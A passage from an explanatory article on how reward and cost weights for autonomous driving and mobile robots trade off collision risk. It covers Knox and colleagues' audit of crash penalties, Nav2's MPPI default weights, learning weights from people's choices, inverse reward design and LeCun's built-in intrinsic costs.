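With the rewards above and a 10 km trip, a successful trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and parking earns 0. Gains and losses cancel when there are 9.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips cover 95 km and the crashed trip covers 5 km, so the *indifference point* is one crash per 100 km. For a reward this simple, it equals the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants at least a million kilometres between crashes therefore needs a penalty of a million. With a penalty of 4, a trip certain to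 crash halfway earns 1, which is more than staying parked earns.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, examined ten in detail and could calculate these totals for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. Even under the most risk-averse of the nine, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the US do.

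That estimate is rough because it multiplies the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. Police reports also miss minor collisions, though these probably explain little of a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

The weights probably reflect what made training work. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

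One argument for low penalties is that they let a robot keep practising while it is still unskilled. Suppose a car still crashes every 20 km. With a crash penalty of 100, it loses a net 4 per kilometre and learns to stay parked, whereas with a penalty of 10 it gains a net 0.5 per kilometre and keeps driving. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022), which trains a driver with a learned world model, reports a similar problem in which the car tends to wait for the episode to end if the penalty for leaving the lane is too large.

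Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning changes as the driver improves, but the acceptable crash rate does not. They suggest starting training with a better policy, or setting the true penalty first and raising the training penalty towards it, so that the final policy is optimized for the true penalty.

### Reward functions since the audit

Low collision penalties persisted. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* subtracts 200 from the reward for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step. Ignoring smaller terms, driving at 8 m/s adds 8 more per step than standing still, so 25 steps offset the penalty for a collision. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car travels 20 m in those 25 steps.

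*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the penalty of 200 for a collision and adds another 200 for every step in which a collision is dangerously close. This penalises the car before it hits anything. It also means that a near miss lasting three steps receives a penalty of 600, more than the 400 for a collision that follows a single such step.

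A low collision penalty can be deliberate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) gives each simulated driver a random collision coefficient between 0 and 1, and a reward of 0.25 per waypoint. At 10 m/s, the penalty for a collision is 0.2 for a driver with a coefficient of 0.1, less than the reward for one waypoint, and 2 for a driver with a coefficient of 1, equal to the reward for eight. The coefficients are random so that the simulation contains varied drivers, and are not judgements about acceptable risk.

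Other designers use benchmark scores as rewards. In the Predictive Driver Model Score, an at-fault collision with another vehicle multiplies the whole score by zero. The rest is a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights 5, 5 and 2. Under the indifference test, a planner can still trade collision risk for progress, even though multiplying by zero resembles a hard constraint. A car that starts at rest and never moves scores 0 for progress and 1 for each of the other two terms, which gives 7/12, or 0.58, overall. A perfect drive scores 1 and a collision scores 0. A planner that maximises the average score would therefore accept up to a 42% chance of a collision in a four-second scene rather than stand still, if the drive is otherwise perfect.

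The score also gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on the scored properties. In each pair, one followed the lane and the other went against it, for 8.8 m on average. The mean scores of the two groups differed by 0.00002.

Training a planner on a score can worsen behaviour that the score leaves out. Training raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction, which was not scored, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. In another planner, NoRD, both improved, perhaps because it started from a much lower score.

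The choice of weights can also change which planner ranks higher. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving benchmark, by default gives progress a weight of 0.3, comfort 0.2 and similarity to human driving 0.5. It reports that raising the weight on progress reverses the ranking of two closely matched planners.

Designers can look for bad trade-offs before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to search a model of the vehicle for behaviour in which other rewards make up for a loss of safety. The designer can then use these counterexamples to correct the reward. The search still requires a definition of unsafe behaviour, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no safety standard with a definition that designers could use in a driving reward.

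### What Nav2 charges for a collision

Nav2 is widely used open-source navigation software for mobile robots. One of its controllers uses MPPI, with a fixed formula for the robot's motion in place of a learned model. Its configuration guide, Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, lists these default weights:

| Term | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Obstacles, using the map's danger values | 3.81 |
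| Staying close to the planned path | 10 |
| Progress along the path | 5 |
| Heading relative to the path | 2.2 |
| Distance to the goal, when near it | 5 |
| Heading at the goal, when near it | 3 |

The guide also lists a collision cost of 1,000,000, but the planner scales this down to about 536 before adding it to the other costs. The code in Nav2's *cost_critic.cpp* multiplies it by 3.81/254 and divides it by the number of positions checked on each trajectory, which is 28 by default.

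Nav2's *path_align_critic.cpp* adds a cost of 10 for each metre that a detour averages from the path. A collision therefore costs as much as a detour that averages 54 m from the path, or 38 m with the weight of 14 in the guide's example configuration. By default, the robot plans 2.8 seconds ahead and moves at up to 0.5 m/s, so it can travel at most 1.4 m in that time. A predicted collision thus costs far more than any detour the robot can consider.

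The penalty for passing close to an obstacle is much smaller. If a trajectory's checked positions have an average danger value of 127, half the value of an obstacle, the penalty is 1.9, the same as for straying an average of 19 cm from the path. If all 28 positions count as near-collisions, the penalty is 4.5, the same as for straying an average of 45 cm. When obstacles block more than 7% of the relevant stretch of path, Nav2 normally drops the penalty for straying, so the robot can go around them more freely.

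The collision cost is the same whether the robot would hit a box or a child. It also varies between versions of Nav2. For an alternative obstacle term, it is 10,000 in the older Humble release and 100,000 in the current guide.

Nav2 has other protections besides these weights. At the default temperature of 0.3, a trajectory that costs 536 more than the best one has practically no influence on MPPI's average. An average of safe trajectories can still hit an obstacle, so Nav2's *optimizer.cpp* sends the final trajectory to a separate validator, which by default checks for collisions up to two seconds ahead. If every sampled trajectory collides, the planner resets and tries once more before reporting that it has no valid command.

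Nav2's developers tuned the defaults by hand, mainly for small robots. They warn users that if the obstacle weight is too high, a robot may not leave open space, because staying put scores better than entering even a slightly risky area. They suggest raising the weight on progress, which reduces the relative weight on obstacles.

### Learning weights from people's choices

A designer can instead calculate weights from people's choices. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking a person to choose between pairs of hypothetical outcomes. If someone prefers the 15 m route C, with no exposure, to the 10 m route A, with an exposure of 4, their λ must be above 1.25. If they then prefer A to a 20 m route with no exposure, their λ must be below 2.5. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten questions can narrow a range of 0 to 10 to about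 0.01. With several weights, each answer rules out part of the region of possible weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

The method relies on every answer being right. If a person whose true λ is 1.5 mistakenly chooses A over C, the method rules out all values above 1.25. Later correct answers can bring the estimate up to 1.25 but no further.

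The method also assumes that a weighted sum can describe the person's preferences. No λ fits someone who likes the compromise route B best. Once that person had chosen B over A, the method would infer a λ so high that C must beat B. It would then choose C without asking the person to compare B and C, so it would not detect the conflict. Shi and Knox describe the absence of conflicting answers as an advantage, but here it would hide the fact that the weighted sum doesn't fit the person's preferences. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how often people's answers cause such problems.

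A person's stated choices may also differ from what they want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the measure can mislead designers when those preferences do not reflect the person's true beliefs.

Knox and colleagues suggest pricing risks using existing evidence of what people will pay to reduce them. If every cost is expressed in dollars, the designer can add them without separate weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death would justify a detour costing up to $11.60. Some harms are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when a car brakes late.

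### Treating the stated weight as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the weight a designer has written as evidence about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer sets λ = 2 after testing a robot only on routes A and C. The robot took C, as the designer wanted, but any λ above 1.25 would have produced the same result. The test therefore shows that the designer's true λ is probably above 1.25, but gives little evidence about whether it is 2 or 5. In a new home, the only safe route is 22 m long. At λ = 2, route A costs 18 and the robot takes it. At λ = 5, route A costs 30 and the safe route is better. With *inverse reward design*, the robot treats both values as possible and plans cautiously, so it would take the safe route.

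In their experiments, this approach helped reduce harmful side effects of badly specified rewards. However, it depends on the designer choosing a weight that works in the original tests. If the robot took A in testing and the designer didn't notice the stove, the method would infer that the exposure was acceptable. A cautious planner also needs an upper limit on λ, because without one it will accept a detour of any length. Knox and colleagues add that such methods traditionally learn only the weights on a fixed list of costs, so they leave out any hazard that isn't on the list.

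More varied tests can reduce the uncertainty. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that would reveal the most about the designer's intentions. It found one, a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the existing reward led the automated car to crash. The search recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty, but the experiments used a simulated designer whose true weights were known. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these into a range of possible true rewards.

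### LeCun's built-in costs

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a planner whose behaviour depends on costs that engineers build in. Training cannot change its *intrinsic cost*. A network called the *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic costs, including those beyond the planner's horizon. The planner looks for actions that minimise the intrinsic cost and the critic's prediction together.

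LeCun later called this approach objective-driven AI and added guardrail objectives, fixed terms meant to keep the system safe whatever task it receives. He argues that such systems would be steerable and safe, while language models that generate one word at a time are inherently hard to control. In August 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as two high-level guardrails, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

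Critics object that someone still has to write these costs. A term for the distance to a person is straightforward, but no one has a comparable formula for empathy. Fixed terms also need weights. The 2022 design sums the weighted terms and lets another module, the configurator, adjust the weights to suit the task. If the configurator set the weight on danger close to zero, it would in effect remove the guardrail without changing the term itself.

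LeCun compares the work to the development of jet engines, which engineers made reliable through gradual refinement. That process depends on someone checking the results, but the collision penalty of 200 was still in use three years after the audit. Knox and colleagues found 13 publications that reward driving habits, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as well as outcomes. LeCun co-wrote one of these, but Knox and colleagues did not calculate the indifference point for that paper.

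The critic raises a different problem, because its predictions can diverge from the fixed cost. Suppose a robot leaves a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove, and a child pulls it a minute later. If the planner looks three seconds ahead, the fixed cost is zero and only the critic can predict the burn. A critic that has never been trained on such an accident may predict no danger, and a search over many plans will tend to favour those whose danger the critic underestimates. Experience can correct the critic, because it learns from the fixed cost, but for rare and serious accidents the correction may come only after someone is hurt, unless designers can create enough realistic examples in simulation.

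Even with the right weight, a fixed cost protects only what it measures, and it is calculated from the robot's learned codes. If those codes omit a hazard's position, as in the maze tests by Mootz and colleagues, the cost cannot change with it. A separate safety encoder can help, but only with hazards that designers have labelled.

One argument for built-in costs is that people can at least inspect a written cost. Knox and colleagues could calculate how many crashes a reward function would allow because its designers had written down the penalty. The same calculation works for LeCun's intrinsic cost but not for the critic, whose predictions someone would have to test case by case.
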